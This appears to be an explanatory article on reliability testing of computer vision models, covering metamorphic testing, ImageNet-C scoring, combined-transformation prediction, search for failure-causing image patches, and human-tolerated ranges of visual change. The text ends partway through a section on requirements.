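# Reliability testing of computer vision models: finding failures that accuracy scores miss

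## What does a reliability test ask that an accuracy score does not?

Reliability testing of computer vision models checks whether a model still works when conditions change, such as when the light fades, the lens is out of focus, or a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place. A vision model is any trained model that takes an image and returns a label, a detection (the position and name of an object), a number such as a steering angle, or a description in words. Software engineers and machine-learning researchers both work on the subject, and much of their interest comes from driving. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) begins with crashes in which, by the paper's account, Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles.

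### How a classifier gets its score

The simplest kind of vision model is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labeled photographs rather than writing rules for it. People label the photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its labels match the human ones on as many photographs as possible. Some of that agreement can come from fitting quirks of those photographs, so developers keep some images out of training and score the finished model on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as depending on this split between training and test data. Developers often also set aside a third portion, which *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, calls validation data, and use it to tune the settings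 of the training algorithm.

The best-known test set of this kind comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 2012 contest version covers 1,000 classes and has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images with held-out labels (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the classification contest then ended. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the model's first answer, is still the most commonly reported metric in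 visual recognition.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of such a fixed, labelled test set that the model gets right:

accuracy = (1/m) × Σ [h(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here m is the number of test images, h(xᵢ) is the model's label for image i, yᵢ is the human label, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A user instead wants to know how likely the model is to be right on a future image. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions under which the score is a good estimate of that probability. The test images must be independent of the model, which rules out, for example, images used to train it. They must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the future images, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers brings the score close to the true probability. In practice, most of the trouble comes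 from the requirement that the distributions match.

### An average over one mix of images

Suppose that a model labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 95%. The set contains 200 night scenes, and the model gets 80 of them right, which is 40%. On the other 9,800 images it makes 380 errors, so there it is right 96.1% of the time. The overall figure is the average of these two rates, with their shares of the test set as weights:

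0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 96.1% ≈ 95%

Now put the same model in a delivery van that does half its driving after dark. Only the weights change:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 96.1% ≈ 68%

This could hardly have shown up in the original score, because a model that got all 200 night scenes wrong would still have scored 94.2%, less than a point lower.

Wiesbrock (2026) gives an example with the same structure in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker wants to guarantee 90% overall. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at about three dogs to four cats, the figure would be 90.7%. He recommends a test set that contains each condition in proportion to how often it occurs in use. This corrects the average, but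 even a correct average is of limited help to somebody who drives at night. If night scenes really make up 2% of use, 95% is the correct overall figure, but the model still gets six in ten night scenes wrong.

Night scenes are an example of a slice, a subset of images that share a describable property. Scoring a model slice by slice requires no new images. *ConceptScope* (2025), for instance, divides the existing test images of each class into four groups, based on how strongly an image shows the class itself and how strongly it shows features that the method flags as a source of bias. It then compares 34 models on these groups. Models that did better on the group most common in training also tended to do better on the rarest, so ordinary accuracy gives some information about performance on unusual images, but not the size of the gap between the two groups. Scores on small slices are also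 imprecise. With only 200 night images, the 40% in the example above has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

The jump from 2% to 50% night scenes is a distribution shift, a difference between the images used in development and those the model receives in use. Here only the proportions change, but a shift can also introduce kinds of images that the developers never collected. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tests a model that has learned a broad class from some of its subtypes on other subtypes, much as if it had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to label different ones. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth. Confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, fell by only 2 to 16 points. An operator who relied on low confidence to flag errors would have missed many of the new ones.

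### Reliability and failure

Hu and colleagues use a definition from a 1990 glossary by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, in which reliability is the ability of a system or component to do its required job in a given environment. The fuller wording in IEEE's *Reliability* is "under stated conditions for a specified period of time". The time period matters for parts that wear out, such as bearings and batteries. A vision model whose parameters stay fixed after training does not wear out, although the world around it may change, so the stated conditions matter more. A reliability test checks whether the model still does what its users require under a specific condition, such as frost on the lens or a pedestrian at dusk.

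The IEEE glossary, as reproduced in Earth System Modeling's *Appendix A*, defines a failure as the inability of a system or one of its parts to do its required job to the specified standard of performance. It defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a failure back to a fault and repair it. Wiesbrock points out that this is not possible with a neural network, because when it labels a cat as a dog, there is no line of code where it went wrong. He also argues that a single wrong label does not show that the system is defective, since some wrong labels are certain to occur and one in 10,000 may be perfectly acceptable.

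Researchers differ on what counts as a failure. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) count a single image on which the model breaks a stated requirement as a detected fault, whereas Hu and colleagues judge a model by its performance over many altered images. The two positions are compatible if "failure" means one unacceptable output and the requirement on the whole model limits how often such outputs may occur under a given condition. The limit can be generous for a harmless mislabelling, but it should be close to zero for accelerating towards a car ten metres ahead.

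### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A test case in conventional software consists of an input and an expected result. For a program that squares numbers, the tester enters 7 and expects 49. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. The squaring program's oracle is one line of arithmetic. A vision model also needs an oracle, a rule that determines whether its output on a test image is acceptable, but there is no comparable formula for recognising a car in an image. Hu and colleagues note that people use machine learning because clear specifications are hard to write.

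Mozumder and colleagues give a driving example: if a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane, the model must not accelerate. The postcondition, not accelerating, is easy to check because the acceleration in the output must be zero or less. The precondition describes the scene, which the model receives as a camera image of 900 by 256 pixels in three colour channels, or about 690,000 numbers. Nobody can specify which values of those numbers amount to "in the same lane". The vehicle may be a van or a motorcycle, the lane may curve, the paint may be worn, or the sun may be low. It is therefore hard for the tester both to produce the inputs that a test should cover and to decide the right output for each one.

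*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) also attributes the difficulty of testing to non-determinism, because a system that keeps learning can give different outputs for the same input over time. A classifier that has finished training does not change in this way, but the tester still lacks the expected answer for a new image.

People can supply the answer by labelling, and Barr and colleagues treat human judgement as the last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate. Labelling is slow, and the labels can be wrong. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation images, they found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects of more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Benchmark accuracy also depends on human labels, so label errors may explain part of a gap of one or two percentage points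 between strong models.

Testers can avoid labelling new data by comparing outputs with each other. They can run several systems built for the same task on the same input and look for disagreement. For vision models, they more often use a metamorphic relation, which states how the outputs on two related inputs should be linked. For example, if a car is still recognisable after slight blurring, its label should stay the same. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the idea to image search, where the top results for an altered query picture should belong to the same category as the original query. The check is only a partial oracle, because a model that calls a cat a dog both before and after the blur still passes. And if the blur is so heavy that no one could recognise the cat, a changed label does not prove that the model failed.

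### Ordinary conditions and deliberate attack

Reliability under ordinary conditions is easy to confuse with resistance to attack. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, while the model's label changes; researchers call the result an adversarial example. *Machine Learning Testing* defines robustness against such changes at a single image x as follows:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, h(x) = h(x′)

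The condition requires every image x′ within a small distance δ of the original to receive the same label. A single exception refutes the claim, even if a camera is unlikely to record that image, because an attacker will look for it. The survey measures robustness in the general sense as the difference between the model's rate of correct answers without the disturbance and its rate with it. Rare exceptions hardly change that difference.

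The two kinds of test also use different images. Frost on a windscreen changes a picture far more than δ allows, so a guarantee for tiny changes does not cover it. Hu and colleagues show pictures of cars with clearly visible changes in contrast, focus and noise. People recognise the cars easily, but ResNet50, a classifier from the family that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, gets them wrong. Conversely, a model may handle rain and dusk well but fail on noise that an attacker has computed for it. The two kinds of test share some tools, such as automatic search for image changes that alter the model's output. A tester who borrows a tool from security research has to check that the images it finds could occur in use.

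### The main families of tests

Mozumder and colleagues divide existing methods of generating test images into those that transform pixels, for example by changing brightness or rotating the picture, and those that vary features of the pictured content. Other methods use existing images instead of generating new ones. Neuron coverage measures how much of a network's internal activity a test set has exercised. According to Wiesbrock, it can point to systematic errors but cannot establish that the model is fit for its purpose. The table includes benchmark accuracy for comparison.

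| Family | What it varies | Where the oracle comes from | What kind of failure it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Nothing: the test set is fixed | Human labels | Too many errors overall on that mix of images |
| Image transformations | Light, blur, weather effects and their strength | A metamorphic relation or the original label | A label that goes wrong although the object is still recognisable |
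| Human-tolerated ranges | The strength of a change, up to the point where people begin to do worse | Experiments with human participants | Loss of performance where people have none |
| Written requirements | Scenes that satisfy the precondition | The postcondition | A breach of a stated rule |
| Input models (explicit descriptions of the images to test) | Combinations of conditions, sometimes weighted by their frequency in use | The description from which the tester chose or built the image | Errors tied to a combination; with frequencies, the expected error rate in use |
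| Search and generative models | Position in the latent space, the compact coordinates from which a model produces images | The class that the image should show | Errors on images that no existing dataset contains |
| Slices | Only the grouping of existing images | Existing labels | A describable group with low accuracy |
| Neuron coverage | Which internal units the test images activate | None of its own | None directly: it shows activity that the tests have not exercised |

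## How are vision models tested under changed and combined image conditions?

To find out whether fog makes a classifier fail, a tester could photograph the same scenes in clear weather and in fog, and have people label the new pictures. It is much cheaper to add fog to photographs that already exist and check whether the model changes its answer. This is metamorphic testing. For an image classifier it has four steps:

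1. Run the model on an image x and record its label, h(x).
2. Apply a transformation T, such as a slight blur, that should not change the right answer.
3. Run the model on the altered image, T(x).
4. Compare the two labels. If h(T(x)) differs from h(x), the model has violated the metamorphic relation.

A tester can find errors without knowing what a photograph shows by comparing the model's answers for the original and an altered copy. If the model returns "cat" for the original and "fox" for a slightly blurred copy, at least one answer is wrong. One photograph can therefore yield dozens of tests, one for each combination of transformation and severity, without new labels.

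A metamorphic relation can also require the output to change. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving models, uses the sine function as an example. A programmer may not know the correct value of sin(0.37), but sin(−0.37) must be the same number with the opposite sign, so running the program on both inputs can reveal an error. In general, the relation has the form

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

where p is the program, f is the change to the input i, and g is the change that should follow in the output. When a tester blurs a photograph, g leaves the label alone. When a tester mirrors a photograph of an empty road, the steering angle should change sign. When the whole image moves 40 pixels to the right, the box that a detector draws around a car should move 40 pixels too.

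Exact equality is too strict for outputs such as steering angles. The relation in *DeepRoad* requires only that the angle be approximately the same in fine and rainy weather, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. A tight tolerance flags harmless differences of a fraction of a degree, but loosening it too far misses real errors.

If the test set already has labels, the tester can instead compare the model's label for the altered image with the human label for the original. This needs no new labels either, because the transformation should not change the right answer. The two methods differ on images that the model mislabeled before the transformation. If the model gives the same wrong label afterward, it passes the comparison between its two outputs but fails the comparison with the human label, even though the transformation did not change its answer.

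### From driving images to a standard benchmark

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to three of the best models from Udacity's self-driving competition. The models predict a steering angle from camera images. The paper uses nine transformations. Adding a constant to every pixel value changes the brightness, and multiplying every value by a constant changes the contrast. Shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the picture imitate a different camera position or a moving object, and filters add blur, fog and rain. The tool looks for combinations that activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. On average, combining transformations doubled the neuron coverage reached by the manual test images.

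The tests produced thousands of errors, many of which Tian and colleagues considered potentially fatal. The count depends on the tolerance and on how many altered images the tool generated, so it does not measure how often a car would steer wrongly in rain. A wrong angle on one frame may not cause a crash, because the model predicts a new angle for the next frame.

Another team with other transformations and another tolerance would get a count that nobody could compare with this one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a fixed set of altered images instead. ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet validation images under 15 transformations, which the paper calls corruptions:

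- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark applies 15 transformations at five severities each, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. They discourage researchers from training on these transformations and ask those who do to say so. Earlier studies had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. A model trained on all 15 transformations might therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail on one it had not seen.

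A companion set, ImageNet-P, measures the stability of a model's predictions without using correct labels. It contains short sequences in which an image changes a little from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the share of steps at which the model's prediction changes. For noise, which does not build up across frames, each prediction is compared with the one for the unaltered first frame.

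### The mean corruption error and its limits

The summary score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each transformation c, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five severities and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

mCE = [CE(1) + … + CE(15)] / 15

E(s,c) is the model's error rate on transformation c at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The division adjusts for difficulty, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. These are some of the scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured:

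| Network | Error on original images | mCE | CE for brightness | CE for glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 69 | 91 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 68 | 98 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 89 |

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over the transformations, its error rate is about 77% of AlexNet's, not that it mislabels 76.7% of the altered images. On the original images its error rate is only 55% of AlexNet's, so its advantage is smaller on the altered images. The ranking of networks can also change. VGG-19 makes fewer errors than ResNet-18 on the original images but has a higher mCE.

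A low mCE can also come from high accuracy on clean images rather than from stability. If a corruption raises model A's error from 30% to 50% and model B's from 10% to 45%, B has the lower corruption error even though its error rose by 35 points, compared with 20 for A. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on the original images before dividing. By that measure, the networks from AlexNet to ResNet hardly improved and may have become slightly worse.

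The average also hides differences between conditions. ResNet-50 makes little more than half as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changes, but 89% as many when images are blurred as if seen through frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over transformations weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, whereas mCE gives all 15 corruption types the same weight. ImageNet-C also reuses the labels of the validation images, including any mistakes in them.

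All four networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores illustrate the measure, not the performance of current classifiers. Scores from different papers are not always comparable because, according to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. Comparing a newer score therefore requires checking both the image preparation and the AlexNet error rates behind it.

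### The number of possible combinations

ImageNet-C applies one transformation at a time, but fog, motion blur and poor light may all affect a car's camera at once. A lane detector that handles fog and motion blur separately may still fail when both are present. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software engineering conference ICSE, estimates how a model performs under such combinations without testing all of them.

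Their robustness score for a given setting is the model's accuracy on the altered test set:

r(σ) = (1/n) × Σ [h(T_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test images, yᵢ is the existing label of image i, and σ lists the severity of each transformation. If the transformations are contrast, scale and blur, in that order, σ = (2, 4, 2) means contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. Level 0 means the tester does not apply the transformation.

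Three transformations with six levels each, zero included, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings:

- 1 with no transformation
- 3 × 5 = 15 with exactly one
- 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 with exactly two
- 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 with all three

Testing all 216 settings of three transformations on 10,000 images means running the model 2.16 million times. A fourth transformation raises the number of settings to 1,296. The number also grows if the order matters, since adding noise and then blurring gives a different picture from blurring and then adding noise. With order included, three transformations give 916 settings.

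Software testers usually handle this problem with combinatorial interaction testing. They assume that most failures involve only a few factors at a time, so they build a small set of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of levels for any two factors occurs at least once. For three transformations with six levels each, 36 tests are enough. This is a good way to find pairs that cause failures, but it does not give the model's score on untested settings.

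### Predicting a combination from its parts

If the transformations acted independently, simple multiplication would fill the gap. In the example that Arif and colleagues give, the model scores 0.9 under the first transformation alone, 0.8 under the second and 0.7 under the third. The prediction for the first two together is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for all three it is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

This product is too low because each of the three scores includes the errors the model makes on untransformed images, so multiplying the scores counts those errors three times. For example, if the three transformations changed nothing, a model with a baseline accuracy of 0.947 would score 0.947 under each of them and under all three together, but the product would be 0.947³ ≈ 0.849.

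To correct for this, divide each score by the baseline accuracy, which gives the share of initially correct answers that survive the transformation. Then multiply the three shares and apply the baseline once:

0.947 × (0.9/0.947) × (0.8/0.947) × (0.7/0.947) = 0.504/0.947² ≈ 0.562

The correction assumes that transformations never turn wrong answers into right ones. They occasionally do, but with a baseline of 0.947, there are few wrong answers to begin with.

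Even the corrected product is accurate only if the effects are independent, and the actual combined score can be higher or lower. For example, a model may miss a small, half-hidden object under either blur or noise. The two transformations then cause failures on the same images, so the combined score is higher than the product. Low contrast and blur may each leave an outline just visible but erase it when they occur together, which makes the combined score lower.

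Arif and colleagues propose to check independence with a chi-square test. The tester runs all settings with one or two transformations and compares the 75 measured two-transformation scores with the products of the single scores:

χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / [predicted × (1 − predicted)/N]

N is the number of images per setting. The denominator is the variance expected from chance alone, so if the transformations act independently, each term averages about 1 and the sum is about 75. A much larger sum means at least some of the transformations interact. If the test finds no interaction, the tester can calculate the 125 remaining scores instead of measuring them.

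Baseline errors also distort this test. With 10,000 images, the prediction of 0.72 for two transformations has a standard error of about 0.0045. For a model with baseline accuracy 0.947, the corrected prediction is 0.72/0.947 ≈ 0.760, which is about nine standard errors away. The test on raw products would therefore indicate an interaction between two transformations that act independently. The formula should use the corrected predictions instead.

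### A random forest in place of multiplication

Arif and colleagues' reported results come from a random forest, a standard prediction method that can learn interactions from data, rather than from multiplication. The forest averages the results of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the blur is above level 2, and returns the share of correct answers among the training cases in the same group.

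The tester first chooses the transformations and severities. The tool then runs the model on the 91 settings with at most two transformations. Each altered image becomes one training case for the forest, made up of the severities and a 1 if the model got the image right or a 0 if it didn't. The forest then predicts the score for each of the 125 settings with three transformations. The tester can ask for the average score over any region, such as all settings with zoom above level 2.

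The tool also saves work by stopping early. For each setting, it runs the model on batches of 100 images until the last few batch scores differ by less than 0.005. Scores for a batch of 100 can only change in steps of 0.01, so the published algorithm stops only when successive batches have identical scores. Some matches will be coincidences, but the forest's error stayed small when the tool stopped early.

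Arif and colleagues evaluated the method on four vision tasks and one language task. They also ran every combination for each task to compare the predictions with the true scores. The last column shows how many model runs the method saved for three transformations.

| Task | Test items | Model | Accuracy without changes | Transformations | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 72.7% |
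| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 61.6% |
| Objects in driving images | 1,000 | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast | 73.2% |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | CNN-SE | 97.6% | Darkening, video transmission errors, blur | 83% |
| Pairs of questions (text) | 1,000 | RoBERTa | 91.2% | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 58% |

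The paper puts the saving at 60 to 80% and the aggregate error below 7%. More than 90% of the individual predictions were within 0.1 of the true score, but this share somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it includes the settings the forest was trained on. A harder test is the region where all three severities are 3 or higher, which contains 27 settings, none of them in the training data. The error in the average score reached 0.109 there, so if the forest predicts an average of 0.50, the true average could be about 0.39 or 0.61.

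Scores at high severities are hard to predict with a forest because each tree can only return averages of scores in its training data. If no pair of transformations pushed the score below 0.3, the forest cannot predict 0.1 for three transformations at full strength. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's configuration based on its error on measured scores for three combined transformations. A user who skips those tests cannot tune the forest this way and may see somewhat larger errors.

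Choosing the simple settings first seems to be a good strategy. With both three and four transformations, the forest's predictions were worse when Arif and colleagues trained it on the same number of settings picked at random from the whole space. They recommend also measuring a few settings that combine three or more transformations if the tester suspects an effect that appears only in such combinations. This improved the predictions in their experiments.

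### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Testing on a grid of severities works well for measuring average performance, but searching is a more efficient way to find how small a change can make a model fail. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) applies search to a robot at the Danish Technological Institute that takes old laptops apart. A detector has to find the screws, and if it gets one wrong, the robot may damage the laptop or need human help.

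The tool PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the photograph. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one each for its radius and spread, and three for the shifts in blue, green and red, which are at most 48 on a scale of 0 to 255. PROBE searches for patches that minimise three quantities at once: the detector's confidence in correct detections, the accuracy of its boxes, and the size and strength of the patch. Box accuracy is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An evolutionary algorithm keeps 40 patches, favours those that no other patch beats on all three quantities, and recombines and mutates them over 500 generations.

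Isaku and colleagues compared this with random search on the same budget of 20,000 trials per run, using three versions of the detector:

| Detector's training images | Failures, PROBE | Failures, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The failure-causing patches that PROBE found were also smaller and weaker. The percentages are shares of the patches each search returned, so they compare the two searches and do not estimate how often the robot fails in use. The 802 photographs came from the detectors' training data, which makes the failures more striking, but the results do not show how the detectors would perform on new laptops.

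The researchers also tested the patches found on each detector against the other two, using 25 separate photographs. Patches found on the second detector made the first fail in 29.8% of cases, but patches found on the first made the third fail in only 0.8%. So testing a new version of a model on old failures is an easy first check, although a version that passes may have weaknesses of its own.

### Changes that leave the answer intact

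Transforming an image can make a detection less confident or less precise without making it wrong. Isaku and colleagues counted a violation when a detection stayed correct but its confidence or its IoU changed by more than 0.05. For the detector trained only on black screws, 17.8% of the patches that caused no failure violated the confidence rule and 10.5% violated the IoU rule, compared with about 1% and 0.02% for the detector trained with fixtures. In one example, the IoU falls from 0.92 to 0.78. The screw still counts as found, but the shift may matter to a robot that must place a screwdriver on it.

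Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, study the same effect in models that answer written questions about an image. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and altered the images. They kept questions on which three small models' answers varied with the severity of the alteration, then selected from these for variety of content. The resulting set, BENCH-C, has 849 questions. Applying 19 transformations at five severities produced 80,655 altered images, on which they tested 13 models.

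Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of about seven percentage points, because 12% of answers changed from right to wrong and only 5% changed from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on the original images, 66.7%, but also the largest average loss, 11.5 points. Falcon2 lost only 4.0 points, but it started at 44.1%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

Sui and colleagues capture weakened answers using the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. For a right answer, they measure how far the top probability is below 1, and for a wrong answer, how far it is above 0. Suppose a model picks the right option with a probability of 0.9, and after the image is blurred still picks it, but with a probability of 0.5. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, and their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) for this image is −0.4, although accuracy has not changed. The score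 includes an extra penalty if a model's answers match its confidence less well while it grows more certain, and a smaller reward if the match improves while it grows less certain.

On the altered images, Qwen2.5-VL still had the highest accuracy of all 13 models, 55.2%, but the worst RAS. Ranking the models by how many points of accuracy they lost gives nearly the same order as RAS, with no model more than two places apart in the two rankings. The probabilities are more useful for examining individual answers than for ranking models, for example to find answers that are close to changing. Because the selection favoured questions sensitive to image changes, the failure rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary questions. BENCH-C applies one transformation at a time, so it doesn't test combinations.

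### Tracing a failure to one module

Many vision systems run several models in sequence, and a test of the final output does not show which model failed. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, write a separate metamorphic relation for each module and record which modules run on the original and on the altered image. Their main example is a rail-inspection system in which a detector finds objects near the track and five classifiers analyze some of them further, for instance to read the number on a speed sign.

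A classifier passes if its label stays the same. The detector passes if it reports no new objects, its remaining boxes overlap the original ones with an IoU above 0.9, and their labels stay the same. The system fails if any module breaks its relation. For each module, the tester calculates the share of system failures in which that module broke its relation, then divides that share by the sum of all modules' shares, so that the results can serve as shares of the blame.

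The images came from a public set of railway scenes, altered with a library of 15 transformations based on ImageNet-C. Under fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The detector had the highest score for every transformation reported. The scores for each transformation are shares that should add up to 1, but the published ones add up to 0.85 for fog and 1.05 for brightness, so the ranking of the modules is more informative than the numbers. Chowdhury and D'Souza also caution that the scores show correlation, not cause. For example, a classifier may fail because the detector drew a box in the wrong place and passed it a badly cropped sign.

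The choice of relations matters at least as much. The detector's relations forbid new detections but allow existing ones to disappear, so a detector that finds nothing in fog would pass. The record of which modules ran could reveal a missed speed sign, because the sign classifier would no longer run, but not a missed obstacle that has no classifier.

Chowdhury and D'Souza checked the method by estimating the accuracy of three classifiers on altered CIFAR-10 images. The estimates were 84.9%, 81.7% and 81.3%, and the true figures were 83.1%, 79.8% and 80.0%. All three estimates are one to two points too high, as one would expect if some wrong answers stayed the same. The errors are small, but they change which classifier ranks last. The third had the lowest estimate, but the second was slightly less accurate.

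### Where altered images mislead

All these tests depend on how well the transformation imitates the real condition. A simple blur filter softens the whole picture evenly, whereas an out-of-focus lens blurs objects by different amounts depending on their distance. In real fog, distant cars fade before near ones, but a filter cannot calculate this from an ordinary photograph, which contains no measured distances. A realistic rain filter would also have to show the wet road and its reflections. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review of the field, reports the criticism that the filters in *DeepTest* cannot simulate complex weather. To address this, *DeepRoad* uses a generative model to produce rain and snow, but it is also unclear whether those pictures are valid. A model may therefore pass a test with synthetic fog and fail in real fog, or the reverse.

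Strong transformations can also remove the object the model is supposed to find. In the driving task of Arif and colleagues, the fourth level of scaling enlarges the image 4.8 times. If the frame stays the same size, only about one twenty-third of the scene remains in view, so a detector is right to stop reporting a car that was at the edge. Combining transformations makes this more likely, but the sum of their severities is a poor guide to whether the image is still valid. Two altered versions of the same street scene each had severities totaling 10, but Arif and colleagues judged one probably valid and the other probably not.

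Arif and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds automatically with the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from the originals. For the driving images, values up to about 0.06 looked acceptable. The measure was less helpful for the small photographs, because some pictures were still recognisable while others with the same value were not. They leave the cut-off to the user, who may have to inspect the pictures or, as Hu and colleagues did, measure how much change people tolerate.

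## How much image change should a vision model tolerate?

Hu and colleagues base the limit on people. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's. Most drivers can recognise a car through light frost on the windscreen, so a model that takes over part of a driver's work should recognise it too. The requirement no longer applies when the frost is so thick that people start to make mistakes. To use this rule, a tester has to measure how much an image has changed and find the point at which people begin to fail.

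### Measuring visible change

The settings of a transformation are a poor guide to what people see. The same increase in brightness may reveal a car in a dark photograph and make one harder to see in a bright photograph. Some transformations have several settings, and the effect of one depends on the others. The average squared difference between pixel values is no better, because it does not match people's impression of how much an image has changed.

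Hu and colleagues therefore define the visual change Δv between an original image x and its altered copy x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VIF, or Visual Information Fidelity, is an existing formula that uses the statistics of natural images to estimate how much of the original's visual information survives in the copy. It gives 1 for a copy as good as the original, less for a worse one, and more than 1 for an improved one. A second formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, identifies changes that people cannot see. A computer can calculate both without human judgments. In the frost example on Hu and colleagues' poster, a Δv of 0.005 is a minimal change, 0.71 is a reasonable one, and at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object.

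VIF suits changes such as noise, blur, and shifts in brightness or colour, but not geometric changes such as rotation, so the method leaves out some transformations that metamorphic testing uses. Two transformations with the same Δv may not be equally difficult, so each transformation needs its own limit.

### Choosing which changes to test

The transformations come from a hazard checklist. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted a standard method of risk analysis to computer vision. They followed information from the light source, through the air or other medium and the objects, to the camera and the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations and described them with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. They then combined each parameter with each of 17 guide words, such as "less", "part of" and "reverse", and considered what each of the 884 combinations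 could mean. For example, "part of" suggests an object partly hidden by another. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

Hu and colleagues used a version with 1,470 entries. They kept 954 and dropped those about the algorithm, the number of observers and timing, because altering a single image cannot imitate them. A transformation counts as safety-related if it imitates one of the remaining entries. For example, defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus camera. Of 50 transformations in two software collections, 45 qualified, and 31 of those can produce a continuous range of images. Hu and colleagues then chose one transformation per entry, which left eight.

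This last step saves a lot of work but loses variety. *Transformations Collection*, the supplement that lists the matches, puts frost, snow, fog and frosted glass under one entry, the texture of the medium. Frost therefore represents all four, although a model that handles frost may still fail in fog. The checklist also does not show how often a hazard occurs or whether a filter imitates it well.

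The group returned to the choice of transformations in a second paper, *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022). Their poster outlines a method that automatically extracts the change in the scene, such as "frost on the windshield", from written descriptions of hazardous situations and matches it with the description of a transformation, such as "add artificial frost".

### Two requirements

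The range of visual change within which people's performance does not measurably drop is the human-tolerated range. Hu and colleagues use it in two requirements. Correctness-preservation means that the model must be at least as accurate on altered images within the range as on the originals:

m(f, f\*, P(T, t_c)) ≥ m(f, f\*, P(X))

Here f is the model, f\* gives the correct labels, and m measures performance, such as accuracy for a classifier. P(X) is the distribution of original images, and P(T, t_c) is the distribution of images altered by transformation T with a visual change of at most t_c. The tester needs labels to check this.

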